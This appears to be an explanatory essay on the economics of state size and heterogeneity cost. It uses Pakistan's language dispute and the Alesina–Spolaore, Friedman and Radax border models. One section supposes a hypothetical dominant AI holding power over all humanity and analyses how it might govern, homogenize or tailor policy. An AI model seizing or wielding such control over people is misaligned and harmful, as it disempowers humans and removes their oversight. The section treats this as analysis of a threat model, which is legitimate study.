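# Preference differences and the cost of governing larger populations: would a dominant AI face it?

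## What it means for a larger population to cost more to govern

The economics of political borders studies why states are the size they are. Its central claim is that a larger population brings both a benefit and a drawback. It spreads the cost of courts, armies and roads over more taxpayers, but it also usually holds a wider range of languages, religions and views about what the law should be, so any single policy suits a smaller share of people well. Economists use the term heterogeneity cost for the loss that arises when people with different preferences share one policy. It is their main explanation for why states do not keep growing until one covers the world.

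Pakistan's choice of an official language is an example. The partition of British India in 1947 left the new country in two halves, more than 1,000 miles apart. In February 1948 Dhirendranath Datta, a member of the Constituent Assembly from the eastern half, moved that the assembly accept Bengali (Bangla) alongside English and Urdu. Bengali was the mother tongue of 56 percent of the population and Urdu the primary language of 3 percent, according to *The Language Movement in Bangladesh* (2026). Datta gave the example of a villager who has to use stamp paper, the official paper for contracts and sale deeds, but cannot understand it because the text is in English or Urdu. The prime minister, Liaquat Ali Khan, refused, saying that Pakistan was a Muslim country and should have the language of the Muslim nation, by which he meant Urdu. The newspaper Dawn reported that he denied wanting to oust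 Bengali, and that the Muslim members for Bengal did not support Datta.

A month later Muhammad Ali Jinnah, Pakistan's founder, went to Dhaka, the eastern capital, and repeated the decision. According to a British report of the visit, reproduced in The National Archives' *The Independence of Bangladesh in 1971*, he insisted on Urdu as the state language but left the provincial language of East Bengal to "the will of people". Protests grew anyway. In February 1952 police in Dhaka killed several demonstrators, and by the mid-1950s the government had accepted Bengali as a second state language. The linguist Tariq Rahman, in a lecture covered by Dawn, said this came too late because Bengali had already become a symbol of resistance. In 1971, after a nine-month war, Pakistan lost its eastern half, where more than half of its people lived.

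The language law was only one cause of the loss, and the National Archives list other grievances. The east had more people but got less government money, and from the early 1950s income per person grew three times as fast in the west. Relief was minimal after a cyclone killed 300,000 to 500,000 people in November 1970. The government then voided an election that an eastern party had won. The law was an early source of conflict between the two halves, and a clear one because a single language policy applied to everyone in the country.

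### Public goods and private goods

A public good, in the sense relevant to the size of states, is something a government supplies and all its subjects share, whether or not they like its form. *The Economics of Political Borders* (Spolaore 2012) lists a legal system, defense, policing, a currency, public health and communications among its examples. Such goods are non-rival, meaning that one person's use takes nothing away from another's. The same law code can serve one million people or ten million.

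Governments have economies of scale because a larger population spreads fixed costs over more people. Suppose that a supreme court, a law code and a land registry cost 100 million dollars a year however many people they serve. That is 100 dollars per person in a country of one million, 10 dollars in a country of ten million, and one dollar in a country of 100 million. Real services also have costs that rise with population, but the average cost per person still falls as long as the fixed part is large. Consistent with this, Spolaore cites findings that government spending takes a smaller share of national income in more populous countries and that Japanese municipalities show large economies of scale in local services. He notes that a single world government would be most efficient if nothing else mattered.

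The obstacle is disagreement about public goods. Disagreement about private goods, which people buy and use separately, does no comparable harm and often helps. In Spolaore's example, a society where some people prefer turkey sandwiches and others chicken can be better off than one where everybody wants the same kind, because it can use more of its resources. His later survey, *The Economic Approach to Political Borders* (Spolaore 2022), adds that a town runs more smoothly when some people like to start work early and others late than when everybody wants the same shift. People don't have to agree on these things, because each person's choice leaves the others free to make their own.

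Two neighbors have to share a legal system even if they want different laws. If they disagree about inheritance law, they still need one court to settle who owns the field between their houses. They also have to share a foreign policy and, to a large extent, an official language. Providing one version of a public good for everybody lowers the cost per person, but it also creates conflict when people want different versions. A reviewer of Alesina and Spolaore's book *The Size of Nations*, writing for the Independent Institute, called this the "one size fits all problem". *On the Number and Size of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1997) had already formally modeled the trade-off between scale and heterogeneity.

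A government can often accommodate different preferences by supplying two versions of a public good, such as two official languages or separate family law for separate religions. But each version has its own fixed cost, so the government loses some of the economies of scale that made a large state attractive. Some choices, such as whether to go to war, have to be the same for all citizens.

### Who bears the cost

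To say that a varied population "costs more to govern" can mean that the subjects are worse off, that the ruler is worse off, or that administration is more expensive. Writers often conflate these, although one can change without the others and a ruler may care about only some of them.

Datta's villager bears the subjects' loss. He signs a deed he cannot read, pays someone to read it to him, or does without. This loss does not appear in the government's accounts, but it is just as real even if he never complains. Its size depends on how far the policy is from the one he would choose and how much he minds the difference. Spolaore thinks it safe to assume that most people will trade some autonomy for income and some income for autonomy. If he is right, one can in principle measure the loss as the payment that would leave the villager as well off under the current policy as he would be under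 the one he prefers.

The ruler loses when subjects act on their discontent, or when the ruler spends something to stop them. The losses include the cost of repression, lost revenue, territory that breaks away, and concessions, meaning money, autonomy or exemptions that a ruler grants a group to keep it from resisting or leaving. Pakistan suffered all of these losses. The recognition of Bengali was a concession. In March 1971 the eastern leader Sheikh Mujibur Rahman called on his followers to pay no taxes, told banks to send no money to the west, and told rail and port workers to stop work if the army used them to bring in forces. These measures imposed direct losses on the government in the west, and the army's invasion later that month began a far more expensive attempt to end them.

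How much of the subjects' loss becomes a loss for the ruler depends on what the subjects can do about it. A group with a friendly army across the border, as the Bengalis had in India, can inflict a large loss on its ruler over a moderate grievance. If a group cannot organize, it may suffer a great deal while its ruler loses almost nothing. This is why regimes matter in this literature. A column on the subject in The Tufts Daily (2005) observed that non-democratic rulers may build inefficiently large countries and empires because they are less concerned with their subjects' preferences. Such states can still benefit the ruler even though their size is inefficient for the population.

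The most ordinary of these costs is administrative expense, which includes translators, bilingual clerks, parallel textbooks, and judges who know more than one body of customary law. *Top legislature official* (张, 2026) reported in June 2026 on a briefing where an official of China's legislature displayed a draft law on ethnic unity in seven minority languages. Translating a statute takes about the same work whether ten million people read the language or ten thousand, so this expense depends far more on the number of languages than on the number of people. It also tends to be lower when the subjects lose more. Pakistan's Urdu policy saved the state from having to work in another language, but it left the villager with a deed he couldn't read. Datta's motion would have increased spending on printing and interpreting, and it might have saved the government a great deal of trouble later, though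 nobody can know that.

### Number of people and range of preferences

None of these costs comes from population as such. Take a country of ten million in which nine million people speak language A, one million speak language B, and the government works only in A. The policy fits one person in ten badly. Now add ten million people:

| Who joins | Speakers of A | Speakers of B | Share whom the policy fits badly |
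|---|---|---|---|
| Ten million with the same mix | 18 million | 2 million | 10% |
| Ten million speakers of A | 19 million | 1 million | 5% |
| Ten million speakers of B | 9 million | 11 million | 55% |

The population doubles in every row, and every row brings the same saving on fixed costs. With the same mix, the number of badly served people doubles but the average loss per person stays where it was. With ten million more speakers of A, the average loss falls by half. Only when the newcomers differ from the people whom the policy already suits does the average rise. (In that last case a government that cared about the total would switch to B. Pakistan's did not reason this way, since it had picked a language that hardly anyone spoke at home.)

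Pakistan also shows that population size is an unreliable guide to diversity. The east was the more populous half, but it was less diverse in language. Bengali dominated there, while the west had a variety of languages, according to Bitter Winter. The east was more diverse in religion. Figures given by Bangash, a historian of Pakistan, put the non-Muslim share at about 5 percent in the west within a few years of independence and at nearly 20 percent in the east through the first decade. Which half was more diverse therefore depends on whether the policy in question was about language or religion.

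Economists who link size to heterogeneity are making a claim about what happens when a given state expands. It usually takes in the next region, where people tend to differ from those it already governs. This does not imply that big countries are more diverse than small ones on average. Spolaore compares states to houses before modern heating. Large houses were colder, so people in cold climates built small ones. A visitor might find the small houses of the north colder than the big houses of the south and conclude that size does not matter, but any of the northern houses would be colder still if it were larger. Similarly, people in very diverse regions may have formed small states because large ones would have been unbearable.

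Differences in preferences are also hard to measure. The usual measure is fractionalization, the probability that two people drawn at random from a country belong to different ethnic, linguistic or religious groups. Spolaore calls such measures imperfect proxies for what people want from government and how strongly they want it. The importance of these group divisions also changes over time. In the Low Countries, the division between Protestants and Catholics once helped determine the borders, but the division between Dutch and French speakers has recently mattered more.

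The dispute over size is far older than economics. Aristotle wrote that experience showed a populous state was difficult or impossible to govern by good laws. He objected to the number of people, because the Greek ideal he was defending was a city small enough for everybody to know everybody else. Montesquieu complained in 1748 that in a large republic a thousand considerations override the common good, whereas citizens of a small one feel it more strongly and know it better. American opponents of the proposed federal constitution drew on such views in 1787, but they objected to variety as well as size. They thought a republic so large, with "such a heterogeneous population", was absurd. James Madison answered in the tenth *Federalist* paper that variety was a protection, because a majority in a large and mixed community would find it harder to impose its will on a minority. His answer concerns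 the loss to subjects and assumes that majorities make the law, so it offers no similar protection against a ruler who needs no majority.

### A dominant AI and its possible responses

A dominant AI is an AI system, or group of systems acting as one, that no rival can displace from control of the world. No such AI exists. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) examines how one very capable system, or several cooperating, might come to hold power on this scale. Bales calls the case for expecting the most extreme forms of such power speculative, and he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. The idea is still useful for thinking about heterogeneity cost because it combines a ruler that no rival can displace with the largest possible population.

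Bales distinguishes several meanings of "control." Power over people is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not, and an agent can have it without using it. Humanity is disenfranchised, in his terms, to the extent that humans lack influence over the decisions that shape civilization. An AI could disenfranchise humanity and still leave most of daily life alone. Heterogeneity cost comes from shared policy, so an AI that held power over everyone but made no rules for them would not create this cost by imposing ill-fitting laws. The cost can arise only where the AI governs, such as when it runs courts, allocates land, or decides which language an office answers in.

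The definition leaves open what the AI wants and whether it needs anything from the people it rules. An AI that valued human well-being would count its subjects' loss as its own, while one that wanted only labor or an absence of unrest would care about that loss only to the extent that discontent interfered with those aims. A ruler of the whole world would have no new regions to annex, so its population would grow mainly through births, and children tend to resemble the existing population more than newly conquered people do. If so, a dominant AI would face the full range of human preferences from the start, and further population growth might add little to that range. This is an inference from the distinction between the number of people and the range of their preferences, since nobody has observed such a ruler.

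Human governments have tried each of the responses open to a dominant AI. It could ignore differences by setting one policy for everyone, leaving people's preferences as they are and accepting the consequences. Or it could homogenize its subjects, using schooling, persuasion or force to make them more alike in language, values or loyalty. China's March 2026 law on ethnic unity is a current example of homogenization. According to Hindustan Times' *China's 'one language' push with a nationalism law sparks concern for minorities*, the law makes Mandarin the basic language of instruction from kindergarten through high school and the language of all official business. The Chinese government argues that this improves the job prospects of minority youth, while the UN's human rights chief warned that it risks writing assimilation into law. The line between ignoring and homogenizing is not always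 sharp. Khan defended Urdu partly because he believed a common language would unite Pakistan's many peoples into one nation, so a policy that disregarded what Bengalis wanted was also meant to change them.

Tailoring means giving different people or groups different policies, services or messages under one ruler. Datta's motion asked for a modest amount of it. Jinnah offered less when he kept Urdu as the state language but let East Bengal choose the language of its provincial offices.

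## Models in which the population votes on its borders

Datta could propose a second official language, but East Bengal never got a vote on leaving Pakistan. Economic models of borders often assume instead that people decide which state they belong to. Such votes are rare, though Scotland held one in 2014. In his 2022 survey, Spolaore treats the borders voters would choose mainly as a benchmark, to compare with the borders that would serve people best overall and with those that rulers draw without asking anyone.

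### States on a line

Alesina and Spolaore reduced the world to a line of length 1, with people living evenly along it. A person's position on the line stands both for where they live and for what they want from government. Each state is a segment of the line with one government, which also has a position, and people value that government less the further away it is. Radax (2009), in *The number and size of nations revisited*, restates each person's utility as:

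g(1 − a × distance) + income − tax

Here g is the benefit of a government that suits the person perfectly, and a sets how quickly that benefit shrinks with distance. Each unit of distance therefore reduces a person's benefit by ga, measured in the same units as income. Every government costs k regardless of its population, and its residents split that cost equally.

The benefit is negative if a times the distance is more than 1. The economist David Friedman, who reviewed *The Size of Nations* for the Independent Institute, noted that Alesina and Spolaore do not mention this possibility. His example of such a public good was enforced religious conformity, which some people would pay to be rid of.

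To find the efficient number of states, divide the line into N equal segments and put each government in the middle of its segment, where the total distance is smallest. Each state has length 1/N, so its residents live between zero and 1/(2N) from the government, and 1/(4N) away on average. The average loss from distance is ga/(4N). The tax is k divided by 1/N residents, or kN. On average, then, each person bears:

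ga/(4N) + kN

Adding states lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is smallest when ga/(4N²) = k, which gives N = √(ga/4k).

If ga/k is 200, the efficient number of states is √50, or about 7. With seven states, and in units of k, the average person loses 7.1 from distance and pays 7 in tax, a total of 14.1. Under a single world government, the tax falls to 1 but the average loss from distance rises to 50. The total is then 51, more than three and a half times as much.

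The 200 is only an illustration. If ga/k were below 8, one world state would be better than two or more, so the model does not rule out world government. The answer depends on ga/k, which is very hard to measure. Radax points out that it is unclear how to turn real data into distances on a single line.

### When the loss grows faster than the population

Now suppose there is only one government and the population grows. On a line of length L, with the same density of people throughout, the average distance from a government in the middle is L/4. There are L people, so their total loss is gaL²/4. Doubling L doubles the population and quadruples the total loss.

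The subjects bear this loss, while the government's own cost stays at k. With ga = 200 and k = 1, the figures are:

| Share of world population under one policy | Total loss from distance | Average loss | Tax per person | Average loss plus tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.125 | 2.5 | 20 | 22.5 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 20% | 2 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 40% | 8 | 20 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| 100% | 50 | 50 | 1 | 51 |

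When the line doubles in length, the loss quadruples because the newcomers all live beyond the old ends, on average three times as far from the government as the existing residents, and so add three times the existing loss. As with the speakers of languages A and B, newcomers with the same mix of preferences as the existing residents would leave the average loss unchanged, so the cost rises faster than population only if each addition lies further out than the last.

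A dominant AI that set one policy for everyone would be in the bottom row of the table. This inference comes from a model of human states and concerns only what the subjects lose.

### Why voters create too many states

Alesina and Spolaore found that the number of states under majority voting settles at about √(ga/2k) if nobody compensates the people whom a policy suits badly. Radax gives the same formula in his restatement. This number is √2 times the efficient one, so when ga/k is 200, voters end up with 10 states instead of about 7.

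The reason is that the median voter gains more from an extra state than the average voter does. Suppose the world has N equal states, and that moving to N + 1 requires a majority in each of them. The move raises everybody's tax by k and brings people closer to their government by 1/(4N(N + 1)) on average. But half of the residents of each existing state get closer by at least 1/(2N(N + 1)), which is twice the average. The average is lower because some people who lived right next to a government end up near a border and lose a lot, but their votes count the same as everyone else's.

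A majority therefore approves the extra state whenever ga/(2N(N + 1)) exceeds k. With ga/k = 200 and seven states, the median voter gains about 1.8k from being closer and pays k, so the eighth state passes. The average person gains only 0.9k and pays the same k, so people as a whole are worse off. The ninth and tenth states also pass, but the eleventh fails because the median voter would gain only 0.9k.

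People bear 15 on average with ten states, about 6 percent more than the 14.1 they bear with seven. Under a single world policy they would bear 51. If this model is roughly right, voters who split states too readily do much less harm than a ruler who refuses to split them at all.

### A union of three regions

Spolaore's 2012 paper gives a simpler example without the line. Three regions, North, Center and South, have equal populations and equal incomes, and can form either one state or three. He leaves out unions of two regions to keep the algebra short. Let F be the fixed cost per head of a one-region state. In a union, three times as many people share that cost, so each pays F/3 and saves 2F/3. Costs that rise in proportion to population are the same per head either way, so they don't affect the comparison.

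Each region wants a different kind of government. Two thirds of the union's population prefer the kind the Center wants to the kind the South wants, and two thirds prefer it to the kind the North wants, so it wins a majority vote. People in the Center then get exactly what they want, while each person in the North and South bears a heterogeneity cost of h.

The Center always votes for union, since it saves tax and gives up nothing. North and South vote for it only if their tax saving is at least as large as their loss, which requires h/F to be at most 2/3. Three people, one from each region, together save 2F in tax and lose 2h, so union is efficient as long as h/F is at most 1. When h/F is between 2/3 and 1, voters break up an efficient union.

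With F = 9, for instance, a union cuts the tax from 9 to 3 and saves everybody 6. The table gives the net gain from union for three made-up values of h:

| h | Each person in North or South | Each person in Center | One person from each region, added up | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +1 | +6 | +8 | All three regions stay |
| 7.5 | −1.5 | +6 | +3 | North and South leave |
| 10 | −4 | +6 | −2 | North and South leave |

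At h = 7.5, North and South each save 6 in tax by being in the union but lose 7.5, so they leave. Yet the union saves the three people 18 in total, which is more than the 15 that North and South lose. By leaving, North and South gain 3 between them but make the Center lose 6, and nothing in the vote makes them take that loss into account. Spolaore traces the problem to the tax system, because everyone pays the same for a government that suits some people better than others. The Center could afford to pay the other two to stay, but they would have to trust it to keep paying.

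The break-up at h = 10 is efficient, even though the Center still loses 6. A secession that leaves one region worse off may therefore be good or bad overall, and the vote is the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires knowing h, which people in the North and South have an incentive to exaggerate if they expect compensation.

### Changing the assumptions

Alesina and Spolaore chose their assumptions partly to keep the mathematics solvable, and some of the results depend heavily on them. The most consequential may be that people who live near each other also want similar things from government, which rules out a minority scattered among the majority. Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2004) call this assumption "extreme" in a later survey, *Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries*.

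Suppose instead that every place on the line holds the full range of preferences. Splitting a state in two then produces two smaller states with the same disagreements. The average loss is ga/4 however many states there are, while each extra state still adds k to everyone's tax, so the efficient number of states is one. With ga/k = 200, people's average loss and tax together come to 51k, the same as under the single world policy above. Redrawing borders cannot lower this total; only a policy that differs between neighbors could.

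Real populations are somewhere between these extremes. Language often follows geography, as it did in East Bengal, but it is an imperfect guide to what people want. Spolaore's 2022 survey cites work by Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, who found little overlap worldwide between ethnic and cultural identity. To the extent that this carries over to preferences about government, states drawn along ethnic lines would remove less disagreement than the line model implies. Petrov drops the line altogether and models how African borders affect both trade costs and the mix of people in each country. He then searches all possible configurations for ones that would improve on the borders left by colonial rule.

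In his Independent Institute review, Friedman also questions the model's assumption that a person twice as far from the government loses twice as much. He argues that if losses rise more steeply, a small group at the edge may suffer enormously without having the votes to change anything, and majority rule then produces too few states.

In a made-up example, a government costs 200, and a state of 100 people pays 2 each for it. Ninety of them are content, but the policy suits ten people at one end so badly that they lose 30 each. If the ten had their own state, they would pay 20 each instead of 2 but avoid the loss of 30, a gain of 12 each. The other ninety would each pay about 0.22 more. Separation would be worth 100 in total, but it would fail by 90 to 10 in a vote of the whole state, because majority voting doesn't take into account how much the minority loses. If the ten could leave by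 their own vote, they would, so the outcome also depends on who gets to vote. Friedman concludes that the model gives no good reason to expect majority voting to produce states of the best size; they could be too large or too small.

The even spread of people along the line matters just as much, because it makes all states the same size. In reality, a few countries are huge and a great many are tiny. Radax replaced the even spread with a family of uneven distributions, controlled by two shape parameters, and used a computer to find the efficient and the stable borders for each. He counted borders as stable if the people living on them had no wish to switch states and a small shift would correct itself. Any borders that are stable under the original model's stricter voting rules also pass this test.

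With a slightly uneven population, the original result still held, but the gap between the stable and the efficient number of states narrowed. With more unevenness, whether there were too many states or too few depended on how much people valued the public good. With a strongly lopsided population, there were too few. Across the population shapes Radax tried, the original result held only for those close to even and was reversed for most.

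In one of his lopsided cases, most people live toward one end of the line and ga/k is 40. If the population were spread evenly, the formulas above would give three states as the efficient number and four under voting. Here the efficient number is still three, but the stable number is two. Someone who lives just outside the crowded state would rather belong to it, because its government is close by and its many taxpayers keep the tax low. When that person joins, the tax falls a little further for the next one along. The crowded state keeps growing until the extra distance to its government outweighs the tax saving, and it ends up with two thirds of the population on one third of the territory.

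By "most cases," Radax means most combinations of two parameters, not most real populations. He says someone still has to find out which distributions occur in reality. He also left out populations with several separate clusters, which he considers more realistic. He did establish that majority voting alone does not imply "too many states."

He also objects that nobody in the model can move, whereas real people sometimes leave a state whose laws they dislike. Another of his complaints is that the model's borders shift by tiny amounts as individuals near them change their minds, which the economist Allan Drazen, whom Radax quotes, thinks describes cities and counties better than nations. Real border changes are expensive and come in large steps, so a badly fitting border can last a long time before anyone finds it worth changing.

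The fixed cost k has its critics too. Friedman doubts that economies of scale dominate at the sizes real countries have. He argues that even a small nation is as big as a large firm and has the same trouble administering itself. Alesina and colleagues accept that administration and congestion could eventually cancel the benefits of size, but they expect this only in very large countries, and the median country in 2000 had about six million people. Their answer is reasonable for countries the size of Denmark or Laos, but it is not very reassuring for a world government, which would be larger than any state either side could use as evidence.

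These objections don't affect the arithmetic of a single policy on a lengthening line. If newcomers do lie further out, their average loss is higher than that of the people already there, and the total would rise even faster if losses were steeper at the edge. The number of states that voters would choose is a much less robust result.

### Trade and the benefit of size

Sharing the cost of government is only one advantage of a large state. A large state also has a large internal market, and this matters more when it is difficult to trade across borders. In the model of Alesina and colleagues, a country's long-run output per person is proportional to:

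openness + (1 − openness) × size

Size is the country's share of the world, and openness runs from 0, when no trade crosses borders, to 1, when borders do not hinder trade. If openness is 0.5, a country that grows from 10 to 20 percent of the world raises its output per person from 0.55 to 0.60, or by about 9 percent. If openness is 0.9, the same growth raises output per person from 0.91 to 0.92, or by about 1 percent. The heterogeneity cost to its citizens is the same in both cases, so freer trade makes smaller states more attractive. When openness reaches 1, a country's size no longer affects its output per person, and the efficient size of a state is the same as in the 1997 model.

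This would help to explain how Luxembourg, with fewer than 500,000 people, could be the richest country in the world in 2000. It also implies that under free trade, even fairly small cultural or linguistic groups can benefit from a state of their own, as Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2000) explain in *Economic integration and political disintegration*. Friedman's examples in the Independent Institute review are Wales and Catalonia, whose people could count on a European market whether or not they seceded. He adds that the effect may partly undo itself, since more states mean more borders for goods to cross, each with its own laws and customs.

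History only partly fits the idea that freer trade favors small states. *Globalization and Political Structure* (Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura, 2016) counts 125 sovereign states in 1820 and only 54 in 1914, after decades of rapidly growing trade that should have increased the number if the idea always held. The number did rise during the second great expansion of trade, from 76 in 1949 to more than 190. Counts for the nineteenth century are uncertain, but they are consistent with the average land area of countries and empires, which grew in the 1800s and shrank after the Second World War.

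Gancia and colleagues explain the reversal by separating two jobs of government. One is to set market rules, such as commercial law. Trade across borders is costly because these rules differ. The other is to settle cultural matters, such as language and education, on which people disagree most. Running the two at different levels means paying for two sets of institutions. While trade is modest, the second set is not worth its cost, so states that want fewer trade barriers merge completely, and their citizens put up with cultural policies that suit them less well. As trade grows, states get larger and the mismatch gets worse. At some point it becomes better to share only the market rules in an economic union, such as the European Union, and leave culture to smaller states.

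The mathematics allows such a switch, but it cannot show that this was the reason for it. Two world wars came between the two waves of trade, and large empires collapsed during the second wave, perhaps for reasons that had little to do with trade. Still, the argument weakens the case for putting everything under one government. In the model of Alesina and colleagues, many small states with no barriers between them produce as much per person as a single world state, so a common market gives no reason to impose a common language or family law.

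## Models of a ruler who needs only part of the population

Monarchs, dictators and colonial powers have drawn far more borders than voters have, and they gave weight to their subjects' wishes mainly when they feared riots or insurrection. Even in the European Union, Spolaore observes, citizens have only occasionally voted on political integration, and governments often disregarded the result. Economists therefore also study borders drawn by a rent-maximizing ruler, who seeks the largest surplus of revenue over the cost of governing. They often call this ruler a "Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's 1651 book.

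### Competition between rulers for territory

David Friedman, the economist who disputes the voting results, published a theory of borders twenty years before Alesina and Spolaore published theirs. In *A Theory of the Size and Shape of Nations* (1977), he treated governments as competitors for land they can tax.

Suppose a province would bring 10 million dollars a year to a ruler who already holds the roads leading into it, but only 6 million to the ruler on its other side. If both fight for it, the second ruler will give up sooner because he has less to gain. Thousand Nations' *Secession Week 2010* (2010) summarizes the theory behind this example for a blog that favors secession. In this theory, the outcome depends on how much military and diplomatic effort each ruler is willing to make, and borders settle where the combined tax revenue of all rulers, minus the cost of collecting it, is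 largest.

Spolaore calls this "a sort of 'Coase theorem' for Leviathans". The Coase theorem holds that if bargaining costs nothing, property ends up with whoever values it most, regardless of who owned it at first. Borders of this kind are efficient for the rulers, but the people who live in the province have no say. The comparison with a market is also loose, because wars destroy part of what the rulers are fighting over.

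According to the abstract of Friedman's paper, reproduced on the blog Isegoria, taxes on trade favor large states and taxes on land rent favor small ones. To see why trade favors large states, suppose 12 boats a day use a river when passage is free, and each dollar of toll drives one boat away. A ruler who holds the whole river charges 6 dollars and collects 36 from six boats. If two rulers hold half the river each, both charge 4 dollars, because neither cares about the revenue its toll costs the other. A boat then pays 8 dollars in total, so only four still come, and the two rulers collect 32 between them. Land cannot move, so a small state can tax it about as well as a large one can.

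Taxes on labor give rulers a reason to care about culture. Workers can leave, but they are less likely to if life abroad means a new language and new customs. Friedman therefore expected states that rely on labor taxes to close their borders or to be culturally homogeneous. This motive is unrelated to how well the law suits people, and a ruler of the whole world would not have it, since workers would have nowhere else to go.

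Friedman found that his theory fit European history since Roman times, though he described his numerical tests as preliminary. One reader of A Thousand Nations objected that the theory applies only to a ruler who keeps the surplus. Officials who do not keep the surplus may prefer expensive tax collection because it gives them jobs.

### Required support

Alesina and Spolaore also assume that borders maximize the combined surplus of all rulers, but they add that each ruler must keep some fraction of the population above a minimum level of well-being to stay in power. This fraction is the required support, written δ (delta). It is 1 if the ruler needs everybody and 0.1 if a tenth of the population is enough.

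On the line of length 1, with N equal states and a government in the middle of each, the cheapest people to satisfy are those who live closest to the government. A fraction δ of each state's residents lives within a distance of δ/(2N). The person at exactly that distance loses gaδ/(2N) because the policy does not fit perfectly, so the ruler must set the tax that much lower to keep this person above the minimum. If everyone pays the same tax, the ruler gives up the same amount on every taxpayer. Each government also costs k. Averaged over the whole population, the rulers therefore bear:

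gaδ/(2N) + kN

This sum is smallest when gaδ/(2N²) = k, which gives N = √(δga/2k).

With ga/k = 200, as before, and amounts in units of k, the results are:

| Required support (δ) | Number of states | Rulers' lost revenue plus fixed costs | Subjects' average loss from distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 14.1 | 7.1 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 6.3 | 16.7 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 2 | 50 |

As δ falls, subjects' heterogeneity cost rises tenfold, while the rulers' costs fall by 90%. A single world state is at least as profitable as two when gaδ/4 ≤ k, which here means δ ≤ 0.02.

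Rulers who must satisfy half the population (δ = 0.5) choose the efficient number of states. The last person they have to satisfy lives at the average distance from the government, so the revenue they lose per person equals their subjects' average loss. Rulers who must satisfy less than half ignore part of that loss and make states too large. Rulers who must satisfy everyone (δ = 1) choose 10 states, the same inefficiently high number that voters choose, because the last person they have to satisfy lives on the border, twice as far from the government as the average resident, and everyone gets the tax cut this person needs.

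This explains why Alesina and Spolaore concluded in 1997 that democratization leads to secessions. If δ, the share of the population whose consent rulers need, rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the number of states rises from 3 to 7, even if nobody votes on borders. Rulers who need broader consent earn more from smaller, more uniform states, so they may break up an empire out of self-interest.

The formula also applies if one ruler holds the whole line. N is then the number of provinces with their own government and policy. A ruler who needed everybody would run 10 provinces, which is a form of tailoring, while a ruler who needed one person in a hundred would impose a single policy on the world.

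The minimum level of well-being does not appear in the formula either. A ruler whose subjects will accept a lower minimum can raise everyone's tax by the same amount, however many states there are, until the tax takes all their income. Spolaore's simplest ruler needs no support and already takes everything, so a policy that suits people badly cannot reduce revenue, and one large state is always the most profitable.

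War is another reason for rulers to want large states. *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 2000) adds to the voting model the risk that people from different countries come into conflict over resources. The number of states becomes √((ga − pe)/2k), where p is the probability of conflict and e is the amount at stake per person. If pe is 100k, voters choose about 7 states instead of 10, because a large state spreads the cost of defense over more taxpayers and has fewer foreigners to fight. Spolaore reports that conflict affects borders more when rulers face weaker democratic constraints. A ruler without rivals would not benefit from this advantage of size.

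### The cost of keeping three regions content

The same logic applies to one ruler's budget in Spolaore's example of a union of North, Center and South. There, a ruler who needs only a third of the population can profit from an inefficient union by looking after the Center. Spolaore does not calculate the cost of satisfying the other regions as well, but his example is easy to extend to include it.

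If F = 9 and h = 7.5, as before, and we count one person from each region, the 18 that a single government saves now goes to the ruler. But the people in North and South, whom the government's policy suits badly, each need a tax cut of 7.5 to stay above the minimum.

The cost of this depends on whom the ruler has to satisfy and on whether different people can pay different taxes. If everybody has to be content and everybody pays the same tax, the Center also receives the cut, although it has nothing to complain about, and the ruler loses 22.5. If the ruler can give the cut to North and South alone, the loss is 15. If only the Center's support matters, there is no loss. The table gives the ruler's net gain from having one state instead of three:

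| h | Everyone must be content, same tax for all | Everyone must be content, individual tax cuts | Only the Center must be content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +3 | +8 | +18 |
| 7.5 | −4.5 | +3 | +18 |
| 10 | −12 | −2 | +18 |

If everyone pays the same tax, the ruler gives up the union exactly when North and South would vote to leave it. With individual tax cuts, the ruler's gain equals the combined gain of the three people, so the ruler keeps the union if it is efficient and dissolves it otherwise. When only the Center matters, the ruler gains 18 however large h is. At h = 10, North and South together lose 20, and the ruler bears none of that loss.

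On the line, individual tax cuts have the same effect. If each person's tax falls by as much as the policy costs them, a ruler who needs everybody's support bears ga/(4N) + kN. This equals people's average burden, so the ruler chooses the efficient number of states, 7, rather than 10. Whether diversity costs the ruler anything therefore depends on how much support the ruler needs, and how much it costs depends on the ruler's ability to treat people differently.

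The two also interact. If the ruler in the three-region example needs two thirds of the population, individual tax cuts cost only 7.5, because the ruler needs only one of North and South. A uniform tax cut still costs 22.5, because a tax low enough for North is low enough for everybody.

Such a tax cut is a preference-based transfer, a payment to people because government policy suits them badly, whatever their income. In their 2000 paper, Alesina and Spolaore assume that governments cannot make these transfers and that everyone in a country pays the same. They give two reasons. The first is that a government cannot observe preferences. The second is that citizens would vote against compensation. The half who live further from the government than the median want as much as possible, the other half want none, and even a tiny administrative cost tips the vote toward none. A ruler does not have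 to hold this vote, but would still have to find out who is really badly served. A ruler who could do that could hold a diverse population together for less.

### Friedman's objection about revolt

Friedman does not believe that a dictator can safely ignore part of the population. In his Independent Institute review, he cites Ambrose Bierce's *Devil's Dictionary*, in which an absolute monarch does as he pleases as long as he pleases the assassins. If anyone desperate enough can threaten the ruler, even without majority support, the ruler has to keep everybody above the minimum. This makes δ effectively 1, and dictators end up with states as small as the ones voters choose. With the numbers used here, a dictator who seems to need only a tenth of the population would still make 10 states, not 3.

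Friedman's conclusion that these states would be inefficiently small depends on everybody paying the same tax. A dictator who feared every subject but could compensate each one separately would choose the efficient size. The rest of the objection does not depend on taxes. Alesina and Spolaore consider how many supporters a ruler needs, while Friedman considers how many enemies a ruler can withstand, and a government that needs few supporters may still be unable to withstand many enemies. They disagree about how much harm a discontented minority can do.

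In the three-region example, suppose that each discontented person in North and South costs the ruler 5 in soldiers, informers and sabotage. Ignoring both regions then costs 10, which is less than the 18 that a single government saves, so the ruler keeps the union and ignores them. If each person costs 12, the total is 24, and the ruler would rather let the regions go or, where individual tax cuts are possible, pay them 15 to stay content. Without such tax cuts, the ruler breaks even at 9 per person. The support a ruler needs therefore depends partly on the cost of repression. It could rise if weapons became easier to get and fall if surveillance became cheaper, even if the constitution stayed the same.

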